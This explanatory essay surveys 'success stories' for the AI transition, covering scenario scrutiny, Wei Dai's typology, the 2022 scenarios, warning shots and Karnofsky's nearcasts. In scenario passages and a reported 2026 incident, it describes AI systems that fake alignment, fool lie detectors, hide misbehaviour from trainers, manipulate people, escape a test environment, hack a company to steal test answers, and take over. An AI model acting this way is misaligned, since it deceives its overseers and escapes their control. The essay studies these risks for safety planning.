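# Success Stories for the AI Transition: What Writing Out Each Step Reveals About Optimistic Plans

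## What a success story is and how writing one can test a plan

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), a success story is a step-by-step account of how the arrival of advanced AI goes well. It can be a forecast, a plan or fiction, but it has to get from the present to a good ending through particular events, such as a company training a certain system, a government reacting and a rival responding. Forecasters and AI safety researchers have written such accounts since about 2019. Some early ones are items on a short list. The longest, the AI Futures Project's book-length *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and follows the United States and China year by year.

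Nearly all success stories use the terms "alignment" and "transformative AI". Alignment means that an AI system has the goals its developers intend and behaves as they intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use "transformative" for their most extreme case, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

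Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Nobody has built it, though the leading companies say they are trying. Many authors expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast because each generation speeds up work on the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, said on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws: Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) that this has partly begun. AI already writes huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, he said, but neither company has automated the whole research process.

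### Forecasts, recommendations, alternative futures and success stories

The word "scenario" covers several kinds of writing that make different claims, and a reader who confuses them will judge a text by the wrong standard.

A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, so events can prove it wrong. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which the AI Futures Project called its "best guess" about the coming decade. Kokotajlo says the method was to write, at each point in the story, the continuation that seemed most likely.

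A recommendation is a claim about what people ought to do, and it doesn't need a story. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers the full text of an agreement to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely, with detailed commentary. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It still recommends the agreement, on the grounds that a race would be worse. A reader can accept or reject that reasoning without picturing the year the agreement comes into force.

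Planners write sets of alternative futures when they do not know which future to expect. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. For the original set, in 2023, the office named five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The office does not estimate how likely any of the futures is. It also leaves out all action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

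*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre says it began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. These allow 512 combinations, which the Centre cut down and grouped by judgement.

A success story has to end well and show how events get there, and it can overlap with the other kinds. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", yet tells it as a story. It recommends the plan without expecting it to be carried out, and predicts what would follow if it were. It is less clear whether a pleasant scenario in a set of alternative futures counts as a success story. In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", labour markets adapt, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure and the economy booms.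 But the scenario was written as a contrast with the other four and is not presented as a route that anybody should take.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote its recommendation as a story to find flaws in it. Its 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the method its name. The writer takes a proposal and tries to write a plausible sequence of events in which it makes the world better. The project thinks many AI policy proposals fail at this step, and that the place where the writer gets stuck is usually the place that needs repair.

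In scenario scrutiny, the policy is part of the story, and the actors in the story react to it. The British government instead tests a policy against its five futures, which don't change in response to the policy.

The writer keeps asking two questions. One is simply what happens next. The other is whether the world is in equilibrium, by which the authors mean that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others do and the limits it faces. If a company or government in the story passes up a move that would plainly benefit it, the writer must either give a reason or let it make the move. The post lists six weaknesses that can come to light this way:

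- Applause lights, meaning appeals to values that nobody opposes. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may discover, on trying to write it out, that there is no proposal behind the words yet.
- Bad analogies. Governments met earlier waves of automation with retraining. The parallel looks weak once a writer has to describe a year in which AI does all knowledge work, say which jobs people retrain for, and estimate how long automated researchers need to build robots for those jobs too.
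- Consequences that nobody has thought through. "Beat China" is a common goal, and the writer Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. Sabotage the Chinese projects? Sell China a licence? Enjoy a year of economic growth and then lose the advantage?
- Optimistic assumptions, above all that some actor ignores its own incentives. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement would by default be racing each other, so some of them will look for a way out of it.
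- Inconsistencies. While drafting their own scenario, the authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement needs verification, that is, ways of checking that the other side is keeping it without relying on its word, and that much of the technology did not exist. They went back and wrote in a crash programme to develop it, and this changed what they wanted governments to do first.
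- Missing the important part of the problem.

*Success Stories for the AI Transition* uses liability law, which makes a developer pay for the harm its AI does, as an example of a reasonable policy that misses the important part. The example is set in the world of *AI 2027*, where an American company called OpenBrain is internally using Agent-4, a system that speeds up AI research fiftyfold. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control to a misaligned system, or it can shut Agent-4 down and let DeepCent take the lead. If Congress had passed a strict liability law the year before, the law might have kept some risky products off the market, but it would hardly affect this choice, because Agent-4 has not yet injured anyone who could sue, and if OpenBrain does lose control, there may be no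 court left to award damages.

A defender of liability can reply that the main threat may be people misusing AI in a world where courts still work and the prospect of damages makes companies careful. The authors welcome this reply because the debate is then about which future is more plausible. They also accept the reply that liability was only ever meant to deal with part of the problem. For such modest measures, they suggest a less demanding exercise: find a story in which the measure makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how much one had to change the default picture to get it. The example is therefore an objection to people who believe in something like *AI 2027* and still offer liability as the answer, not to liability law as a policy.

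Passing the test proves little. A story follows only one path, which its writer may have chosen because the policy works there, and the policy may do badly on all the others. The authors therefore treat a plausible story as necessary for a good policy but not sufficient. They compare it to the blueprint, cost breakdown and structural calculations that a building firm submits with its bid. Submitting these documents isn't enough to win the contract, but requiring them makes it easier for the client to reject unrealistic bids. Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If nobody can write even one plausible story in which a proposal solves the hard problems, something is probably wrong with the proposal, though the writers may instead have lacked imagination.

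One reader objected that the equilibrium question is useless when leaders act on ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that it does not believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. It counts against a plan if a major actor must behave against its incentives for the plan to work, but the plan may still be credible if its author can argue that the actor probably will do so. The logic seems right to me, but judging a plan this way depends heavily on guesses about individual politicians.

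The paper lists four drawbacks of writing a success story. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story has no natural way of showing which parts its author is sure of or which ones matter. A story also takes much longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy policymakers. An author who has been concrete about most things may feel more confident while still being confused about the parts he or she skipped. The paper describes anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk. Even a best guess about the future may be improbable, and people rate an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. To reduce these problems, the paper suggests footnotes, outside reviewers, several scenarios with different starting points, and policies that would work in many of them.

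Few people test their own proposals this way. The AI Futures Project suspects that advocates do not want to find awkward facts about policies they favour, and that testing a rival's policy does little to help them persuade others. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, writes that nobody has publicly gamed out any of the other well-known plans in nearly as much depth, so those plans are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. Larsen led the work on *AI 2040* and is not a neutral judge, but the point does not depend on who makes it. Kokotajlo says that people who have no plan and expect society to muddle through should also be able to describe what that would look like.

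### Asking what success looks like

A related argument applies to research as well as policy. Most work on AI safety can be justified by pointing to a particular disaster it might prevent. For example, companies need better security because somebody might steal a powerful model, and researchers should study models' internals because nobody understands how models reason. Each project makes sense alone, but it can still be unclear what the projects would achieve together.

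Asking what success would look like raises questions that a list of disasters does not. If researchers could align an AI to any values they chose, which values should they choose? If they had reliable methods for controlling AI at a moderate cost, what would make every company use them? People drift towards the problems they know how to work on, and trying to describe the whole solution is one way to notice when this is happening.

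Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, adds that it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. It calls descriptions of how humanity averts catastrophe "theories of victory", and finds less published work on them than on threats. It suggests that a good theory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. The need for sustainability excludes some endings that look happy at first. For example, if the yearly risk of catastrophe settles at 1 per cent, the risk over a century is about 63 per cent.

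### Luck, unusual coordination and unverified alignment

Once the steps are written out, a reader can find out which ones the outcome depends on most. In a short invented story, an AI system being tested in 2028 copies itself to an outside server, and engineers catch it within the hour. A newspaper prints the details. Congress then forbids companies to train more capable systems without a licence, and Chinese companies hold back as well. This gives researchers two more years, during which they find a training method that produces models that pass every alignment test. Companies use the method to build a superintelligence, which cures diseases and does as people ask.

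A step is load-bearing if the good ending does not follow without it. Deleting each step in turn shows which ones are load-bearing. Without the newspaper article, the engineers could still brief Congress themselves, so the story does not need the article. If Chinese companies do not hold back, the American law may only change who builds superintelligence first, so their restraint is load-bearing, although it takes up only half a sentence in the story.

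A stipulated step is one the writer makes true by choice, without claiming it is likely. If the writer of the invented story is recommending the licensing law, they may stipulate that Congress passes it to show what the law would do. *AI 2040* does this on a larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that America is wise in the scenario "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test cannot simply stipulate the political change on which the policy depends.

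The objection holds if the story is meant to show that the policy has a chance. It is weaker if the author only asks what would follow from adopting the policy, since anyone who recommends a policy assumes its adoption in that sense. But a legislature can't enact the discovery of a training method that works, so an author who stipulates that discovery has assumed the result.

Load-bearing steps often depend on luck, on unusual coordination or on unverified alignment, and a reader can check any success story for all three.

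A story depends on luck when it needs a fact or event that nobody in it brings about on purpose. For example, alignment may turn out to be easy, or a warning may come early and do little damage, like the escaped system in the invented story. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, governments start to cooperate because a widely publicised AI incident alarms them. If the first serious incident had come later or done irreversible harm, governments with the same intentions would not have had that opportunity.

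Coordination is unusual when competitors keep a bargain that each could gain by breaking, or keep it longer than comparable bargains have lasted. Asking the equilibrium question is a good way to find steps that depend on such coordination. Verification can make it less unusual, because a party that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Authority matters too, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that every concrete story contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule whom, and who complies without enforcement.

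Unverified alignment is alignment that a story assumes but that none of its characters could have confirmed. The Centre for Future Generations' "Take-off" scenario is an unusually clear case because its two endings share one history up to 2030. In 2027, a small team at the leading company becomes uneasy because its systems behave too perfectly. The company's lie detectors use older models as their baseline, and those models may have the same deceptive habits. Executives dismiss the worry. In one ending, the systems continue to act broadly in line with human welfare, and people grow rich and healthy. In the other, most of the systems had only pretended to be aligned, and they take over in 2032. Nobody in the story could have known in 2030 which ending was coming. An alignment step counts as verified only if the story gives its characters a way to find out if the training has failed.

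## Early lists of ways the AI transition could go well, 2019 to 2022

The earliest success stories were a few lines long. In 2019 the cryptographer Wei Dai posted five of them on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title *AI Safety "Success Stories"*. Dai had noticed that researchers who described their goal as "safe" AI did not always mean the same thing. Asking them which success story their research served showed what they were aiming at and made their work easier to compare. Dai credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with first using "success story" in this sense.

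### Wei Dai's five types

- A sovereign singleton is a superhuman AI that takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. It acts without supervision.
- A pivotal tool does one limited but decisive job, then stops and waits for instructions. One job that came up in the comments was shutting down every rival project that might produce a hostile superintelligence.
- A corrigible contender has no long-term aims of its own and acts on the short-term wishes of the person or group it serves. It has to hold its own against similar AIs with other users, and against unaligned ones if there are any.
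- An interim quality-of-life improver is a fairly weak, fairly safe AI that cures diseases and solves technical problems while world powers hold back anything stronger. Researchers use the time to work out how to build a very capable AI safely.
- A research assistant helps a project that is already ahead of its competitors to get further ahead, in safety or in capability.

Dai then compared what each story asks of researchers, of the AI's users and of the rest of the world.

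| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim quality-of-life improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts without a human in the loop | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on humans being safe | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Lead needed over competing AIs | High | High | None | None | Low |
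| Can afford safety measures that weaken the AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Dai's concern about "humans being safe" was that an obedient AI could give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or persuade them with wrong arguments while sincerely trying to help. The sovereign singleton avoids most of this by leaving people out of its decisions, but then the safety problem is as hard as it can be. The corrigible contender needs neither a lead nor a treaty, but without them it has to compete with AIs whose builders skipped the safety work, so it can't be any weaker than those AIs.

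The research assistant story's low scores in the table cover only the first stage. Dai wrote that such assistants could prepare the way for one of the other, "more definitive" stories, and whichever one followed would add its own requirements.

Commenters disputed some of the ratings. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought the pivotal tool relied little on human safety, because he pictured careful, competent developers using it once to make the world safer. Another commenter replied that this confused how likely people are to fail with how much depends on their not failing. The distinction is useful for reading any success story, since a story can depend heavily on a step that is quite likely to succeed. Shah, whose ideas lay behind the quality-of-life improver, did not think that story had to assume strong coordination. The world might need little coordination if safe AI turned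 out to be as competitive as unsafe AI, but would need a great deal if powerful unaligned AI turned out to be easy to build.

Donald Hobson doubted that researchers could say which story their work served. He argued that the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories, and only a few projects were tied to particular ones. The reply was that this was true to some extent, but that work on safe "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, seemed to be motivated mainly by the pivotal tool story. Both can be right, since a result may be useful in several futures even if the person who produced it had only one in mind. Dai's question, though, is about which future researchers have in mind.

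Dai's list was incomplete. *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, a later typology by Steven Byrnes, also covers people who want to enhance human brains instead and people who don't want anybody to build transformative AI.

### The six scenarios of 2022

Dai named the types after the kind of AI they contain and explained little about how the world comes to have it. By late 2021, LessWrong had a tag for proposed paths to a good outcome. *AI Success Models* (plex, 2021) described these proposals as "(so far) high level overviews". *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, 2022) went further by sketching sequences of events. It quoted a complaint by Holden Karnofsky, then a leading figure in philanthropy, that there was "a big vacuum" where well-thought-out visions of a realistic best case should be.

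Their six scenarios differ first in whether alignment is a problem at all. In one, alignment is easy. Models come to understand human values and don't seek influence, and researchers can look inside them when something malfunctions. The authors point out that fairly simple mechanisms keep some powerful actors roughly aligned with the interests of weaker ones. For example, evolution made parents care for their children, and elections restrain governments. The authors would like this scenario to be true but do not think it likely, because the analogies are weak and a single unaligned AI could do far more damage than a typical market failure.

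The other scenario on this side of the divide, "Alignment by chance", relies on luck. Safety research has produced nothing usable, yet the first transformative AI happens to do roughly what its operators intend. AI safety researchers persuade the operators to have it develop alignment methods for later systems. Governments and companies enforce these methods, which turn out to be so little burden that most developers adopt them willingly. The authors consider this unlikely because it needs both the initial luck and a strategy that stops everyone else from deploying an unaligned system. The operators would also need some way to find out that they had been lucky, because an AI that was only pretending to be aligned would agree to write the methods too. *Possible miracles*, another early forum list, shows its dependence on luck in its title, though its main author, Akash, worried that the word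 "miracles" made success sound extremely improbable.

If alignment is hard, either people solve it together or one player wins the race. In the "Apollo Project" scenario, which covers the second case, a government programme gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety, and other countries give up their own projects in a bargain over access and political goals. Cooperation could happen in three ways. Companies and regulators may build up so many tests, red teams (people paid to make a model fail) and off switches that no model gets past all of them. The United States and China may recognise a shared interest and restrict development until international projects have built robustly aligned AI. Or an accident may frighten everyone into regulating.

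The post also describes about two dozen "catalysts", factors that would make success more likely. Most concern governance, such as protection for whistleblowers, auditing firms, contingency plans and the monitoring of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). The authors thought compute was promising to monitor because few companies can make the most advanced chips and large amounts of computation use too much energy to hide easily. They did not rank the catalysts, and some conflict, such as holding a wide public conversation about AI and keeping the subject among experts so that it does not become partisan.

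### Accident and regulation, link by link

The accident scenario has the most detailed chain of events. By 2040, AI drives cars and largely runs supply chains, the public cares little about AI safety, and many companies ignore alignment problems that don't make their products harder to use. Then an AI system at a finance firm exploits a loophole and amasses a fortune through trades that crash the stock market. Hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs.

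The accident has to come early enough, and it has to be bad enough that nobody can dismiss it as one more market crash but not so bad that governments can no longer respond, all of which is a matter of luck.

Next, AI safety advocates use the public outcry to get restrictive laws passed. This works only if the public blames AI. After a crash, voters might instead blame the firm or the financial regulators, and a ban on automated trading might satisfy them.

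The laws then become a global framework, under which companies may use AIs above a certain capability only after intensive vetting, and may not use them at all for weapons or trading. The scenario includes no explanation of how national outrage leads to a worldwide system. This step needs unusual coordination, because any country that stayed out would gain an advantage, and the paper itself calls it implausible that governments will jointly and effectively regulate something so useful.

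In the last step, slower development gives researchers time, the accident brings in money and talent, and alignment research produces "much better" solutions. Extra time surely helps, but the scenario includes no way for regulators to tell whether the new methods work or merely produce systems that pass the vetting.

The paper rates the scenario as somewhat unlikely, though more likely than easy alignment or the layers of safeguards. It modelled the scenario on nuclear power, which is more regulated and less used than it might have been without accidents. That precedent supports the step from accident to restriction. It gives weaker support for the global framework, because a country can burn gas instead of running reactors but may have no substitute for advanced AI.

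### Whether accidents lead to useful regulation

A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that even a catastrophe would lead to a general slowdown in AI development. If one state's AI caused a global disaster, other states might only get angry at that state and patch the particular weakness. New rules would probably cover the deployment of AI but not its development, and they might apply only to the field where the accident happened. For example, a market crash caused by a trading system would not by default stop companies from building ever larger language models.

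Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, made a more general case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger before the worst happens. Soares treated COVID-19 as a warning shot for biological risk. Tens of millions of people died, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. Few people have a stake in that research, while enormous economic forces push AI forward. Anyone who expects governments to do better with AI therefore has to explain what will be different.

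Replying to Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo called COVID-19 "just one example". He said governments can be competent at one thing and incompetent at an easier one, and suggested perhaps a 10 per cent hope of sane behaviour on AI. Others discussed nuclear non-proliferation, which has gone better than the incentives would suggest, although both superpowers wanted it and could pressure smaller states. Another reply was that a warning shot could help without government action, by bringing more people into alignment research or making it easier for advocates to get companies to adopt particular techniques. One step of the accident scenario could then still happen even if the laws failed, but it wouldn't slow anyone down.

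Later writers asked what separates useful warning shots from useless ones. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a useful one must come early enough, be sudden and shocking, surprise people, visibly involve AI and turn people against further AI development. A workable policy must also be ready. The invented crash would be sudden and shocking. Whether it would turn people against AI development is harder to predict, since banks might respond by buying better AI to watch for rogue trades, much as the paper expects cyberattacks to increase demand for AI in cyberdefence. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises the hope that disasters will win support for AI safety without persuasion. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful about what persuasion could achieve, because if the response could go either way, preparation may decide it.

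In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hobbhahn called it "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" (quoted in Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Within two days of the disclosure, there was a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards. By 4 December, Congress had "three serious frontier AI bills" before it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), all of which would let the government block dangerous models, but none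 had become law.

So an accident far smaller than a global recession was enough to prompt strong proposals, which counts against the bleakest predictions. It is less clear how much of this the accident caused. Kahn and Forlini trace the government's change of attitude to April, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials. In June, before OpenAI's disclosure, the administration temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models. These events fit another remark by the 2022 commenter, who expected growing capabilities to get governments' attention with or without a disaster.

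The incident also had effects that the scenario does not account for. American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because defensive requests looked too much like offensive ones, so the company turned to a Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. New rules also may not cover the stage at which things went wrong. One of the three bills requires approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the escape happened during OpenAI's own testing. On a global framework, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators could not agree whether slowing down would give China the lead.

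### What a few paragraphs leave out

One commenter told Hobbhahn and colleagues that final failure is easier to recognise than final success. If everyone is dead, they will probably stay dead, but one aligned AI does not prevent somebody else from building an unaligned one. If it did prevent this, it would need a worrying amount of power. One author replied that the most realistic outcome was a mixture of approaches that never feels fully stable, like nuclear weapons today "but on steroids". A stable world would probably need either very tough governance, such as keeping all but one actor from building the most advanced AI, or a lot of trust. The author could not think of a realistic scenario that felt more stable than the nuclear situation.

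Another reader asked who controls the aligned AI. Its builders might be malicious, or might mean well and have no idea what to do with it. The authors agreed that this was a gap and said they had left some problems out to keep the post short. A writer can try to avoid the question by describing a process, such as AIs helping people deliberate about values, but *What does success look like* points out that one then has to be sure the process will work.

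Luck and coordination are fairly easy to find in these lists, often because the authors name them. Dai's table has a row for coordination and another for the lead a project needs, and the 2022 authors say which scenarios they doubt and why. Unverified alignment is harder to spot. Dai rates how difficult the safety problems are, but no row covers how anyone would learn that they had been solved. In the scenario with many layers of safeguards, models sometimes fool one test but never all of them. But if a model did fool them all, the people in the story would see the same record until the model acted.

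The writer of a dated narrative would have to specify how long each stage lasts and how others react. The US-China agreement lasts "until" researchers succeed, which could mean three years or thirty, and in thirty years many more countries might be able to train a dangerous system. The Apollo Project depends on other countries seeing that the leader is far ahead, but the authors note that technological leadership is hard to judge accurately, so a rival might reasonably believe it could still catch up. In the accident scenario, the writer would have to decide which company is ahead on the day the market crashes, and what it does with its models while legislators argue.

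## Karnofsky's nearcasts and the case that luck could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who had complained about the lack of realistic best cases, began writing some himself in 2022. He was then running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and he needed to know what to fund. But an action that helps under one theory of the future can do harm under another. Slowing down American AI companies is a good idea if the main danger is misaligned AI, but perhaps a bad one if the main danger is that an authoritarian state develops powerful AI first. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent.

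### Planning for a world much like today's

Karnofsky's answer was nearcasting, which means working out what would happen, and what to do, if transformative AI arrived soon in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from "nowcasting", as when the polling site FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on polling day.

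Karnofsky preferred nearcasting to reasoning about AI in general for practical reasons. A plan for the near case gives people something definite to correct as the world changes. If transformative AI comes soon, people will have little time to think, so early thinking is most valuable in that case. Anyone who repeats the exercise every few years can also see which conclusions survive, whereas a plan for thirty years ahead can't be checked this way. He thought nearcasting was better than most ways of learning about the subject, though he did not call it a good one, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. One reader thought even the name was too flattering, because nowcasters have a track record and nobody has one for transformative AI.

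If the world is still much like today's a year before transformative AI, the change has to be very sudden. Karnofsky thought this suddenness was a key way in which his scenario would probably differ from reality. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes one path on which the assumption holds, a "silent" intelligence explosion that produces human-level AI before the main institutions have changed much. On another path, AI first speeds up the whole economy and becomes a much bigger political issue. A nearcast written before those changes is a poor guide to that world, though somebody could write a new one along the way.

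### A careful company and a standards body

Karnofsky took his setting from *Without specific countermeasures*, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In it, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, at first in a lab with no contact with the real world. The training method is, roughly, to reward Alex whenever human judges approve of what it has done, across many kinds of tasks. A model can earn this approval by doing good work or by fooling the judges. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex, and the story ends in an AI takeover.

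*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) examines what Magma could do about this. In Karnofsky's version, Magma believes it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma faces what he calls action risk (its own system may be misaligned if it goes ahead) and inaction risk (a less careful company may build the same thing if it holds back). It therefore wants an AI safe enough to use against inaction risk, for example by repairing security holes, doing alignment research or helping governments monitor other projects.

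The second main actor is IAIA, an invented "International AI Agency" that might be anything from a private charity to a body with a treaty behind it. It tracks AI projects, sets standards, and censures dangerous projects or has them shut down. The plan for the two of them has three phases:

1. Magma tries to build a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. It tightens security so that nobody steals the model, and looks for deals with competitors, up to mergers, that would reduce the pressure to race. IAIA monitors the other companies.
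2. Magma has such a system, but others may still deploy misaligned ones. It sells or gives away defensive tools and uses its AI to align the next, stronger AI. IAIA requires other developers to match Magma's safety methods. If this is not enough, it may ask governments to suppress dangerous projects, in the worst case by cyberattack or the threat of force.
3. The risk of anyone deploying a misaligned system has become very low. What remains is mostly the danger that people use obedient AI to seize power.

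Karnofsky wrote two success stories within this framework, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and one with a more sudden one. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger. In a gradual takeoff, Magma might have to decide for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than those already in use. In a sudden takeoff, almost everything depends on a few decisions about a single system. The gradual version gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but it requires the standards body to keep more companies compliant for longer.

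Both stories depend on Magma and IAIA repeatedly making good choices, and Karnofsky stipulates that they do. He assumes that each is a good actor in practice as well as in intention, and that each sees the other that way. Magma's lead is partly luck, since no company can arrange for its closest rival to be a year behind or equally cautious. It also matters a lot whether Magma's systems pass the key safety tests the first time, because a system that fails and passes only after more training may have learned what the testers look for instead of how to behave well.

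Karnofsky judged the risk in this scenario "serious but not inevitable". Two forecasters who worked through it in more detail put Magma's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 25 per cent and 56 per cent. Both thought extra effort would make little difference. One estimated that doubling the effort spent on reducing AI risk would change the risk by about 3 per cent in relative terms, and the other estimated 0.4 per cent.

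### The failure story

In January 2023, Karnofsky published a companion piece, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, set in the same near future but with less careful people in charge. They still test their systems and react when something goes wrong.

At first, customer service chatbots give false information and insult people. Companies train them not to, and complaints become rarer. A few years later AI does much of the work in AI research and chip design, and the incidents are worse. AIs fake data to make their algorithms look better, break into bank accounts when told to make money, and manipulate the people who train them. Companies again penalise the bad behaviour, then invent more situations in which it might occur and penalise it there too. The number of known incidents falls again.

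A manager at one company has a chart showing fewer incidents as the AIs get more powerful. A colleague objects that the AIs may only have become better at not getting caught. The company's specialists in reading models' internals once spent about a week studying an AI that had stolen money, but they could not explain why it did so. The manager replies that slowing down would just let a less cautious company take over, and that asking the government to regulate everyone would let other countries catch up. The company and its rivals go ahead.

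AIs soon manage company finances and drone fleets. An AI steals a huge sum from a bank because AIs at the bank have disabled its security system. A party for AI rights, which may consist mostly of people AIs have bribed or manipulated, takes over a small country. Many people demand a halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have replaced the AI behind it with a better one. In the end AIs run everything, and Karnofsky leaves open whether people die out or live on under AI control.

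Magma could have the same chart in either story. Incidents fall in a success story because training has made the systems safe, but in the failure story they fall because training has taught the systems to be careful not to get caught. Karnofsky compares the problem to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked clean for years because he hid his doping unusually well. The stories also differ in other ways, such as security and the presence of a standards body, but Magma could not tell from good conduct in these areas alone which kind of system it had. For that it would need a method such as reliably reading the model's internals, which in the failure story works only late, and people dispute the results.

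Karnofsky does not think alignment would be enough for a good outcome. A government might steal an aligned model and use it to stay in power permanently, or companies might sell "scientist AIs" to people who want weapons that nobody can defend against.

### Success without dignity

In a 2023 essay about what he called "success without dignity", Karnofsky argued that humanity's survival does not depend on a few organisations behaving extremely well, although a reader of these stories could conclude that it does. He assumed that the research fields and communities concerned with misaligned AI would hardly grow in size or influence and would make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was more than 10 per cent.

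The first stage is to get AI that is roughly as capable as people and also safe. Karnofsky thought this might turn out to be trivial or fiendishly hard, depending on several things that nobody could predict:

- How accurately the trainers reward the model. The more often it can score better by deceiving or overpowering its supervisors, the greater the danger.
- What the model learns from the rewards. It might pick up "do what the supervisor is hoping for" or "do whatever gets rewarded". Karnofsky hoped that a model that had read enormous amounts of human writing would already have the first idea, so that a little further training could steer it there.
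- Whether trainers judge each step or only the result. If they judge only the result of a long task, the model has more room to learn tricks that they never see.
- Whether capable AIs naturally develop ambitious goals. Karnofsky considered this undecided.

Every item on this list depends partly on luck, although companies have some influence over the first and third. They might invest in accurate rewards for commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. Karnofsky also described a few countermeasures that needed no new insight but "would need luck": AI watchdogs that look for flaws in other AIs, intense attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and training that uses a model's internal states as evidence of honesty. That training could teach a model to disguise its internal states, but he thought a merely human-level system might not manage this.

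If this works, the second stage begins. One company has safe human-level AI, but someone else may build an unsafe one, and more advanced systems are on the way. Karnofsky saw three ways things could still turn out well. Large numbers of AIs doing research might find a cheap alignment method that works at any level of capability and that everyone adopts. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. Or AI might become so good at repairing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems. He pointed out that safety research would not have to keep pace with capabilities for years, because one decisive result might be enough.

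This stage needs time as well as luck. Karnofsky relied on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which implied that there might be only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A million automated researchers could do a lot in a few months, provided that AI progress at first means more copies rather than much smarter ones. That would be safer, but Karnofsky guessed that smarter ones were more likely. He also expected the countermeasures from the first stage to weaken as AI advanced, because people would find it harder to judge debates between AIs and smarter models would more easily notice when they were being tested.

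At some point people hand much of the safety work over to the AIs. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a company also called Magma, discusses this handover under the heading of human researchers becoming obsolete. A commenter there agreed that a full handover requires AIs at least as wise as the people they replace, which is a stronger requirement than obedience.

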